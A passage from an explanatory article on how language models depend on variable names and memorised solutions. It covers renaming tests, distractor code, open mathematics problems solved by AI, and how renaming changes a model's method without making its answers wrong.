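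Any unusual feature can also distract a model, even if the names stay the same. When Shen and colleagues added a block of code that does nothing, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching code to descriptions fell from 78.3 to 64.0 percent. The three stronger models lost less than 1 point. A good renaming test therefore needs a control that makes some other harmless change.

### Problems with no stored solution

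A model cannot recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture by finding one exception. The systems could still draw on known methods and partial results, as mathematicians do, but combining these into a new proof requires more than recalling stored answers.

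Such systems may still rely on names. Descriptive names are usually accurate, so training does little to discourage this reliance. A renaming test measures how often it causes errors, usually with one attempt per problem. Solving an open problem, however, takes only one correct proof, and a system that can check its work may discard many failed attempts before finding it. The prover in the Lean study was very sensitive to wording but could still succeed on one version of a theorem.

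Names can also change how a model answers without making the answer wrong. GPT-5.2 solved almost all of Işık and Li's propositional logic problems, even though its answers varied when they renamed the symbols. In an example from Rong and colleagues, the method changed too. A model given a function called `binomialCoefficient` recognised the formula and used it to get the answer, 3. When they garbled the names and added irrelevant code, the model worked through the program step by step and got 3 again.
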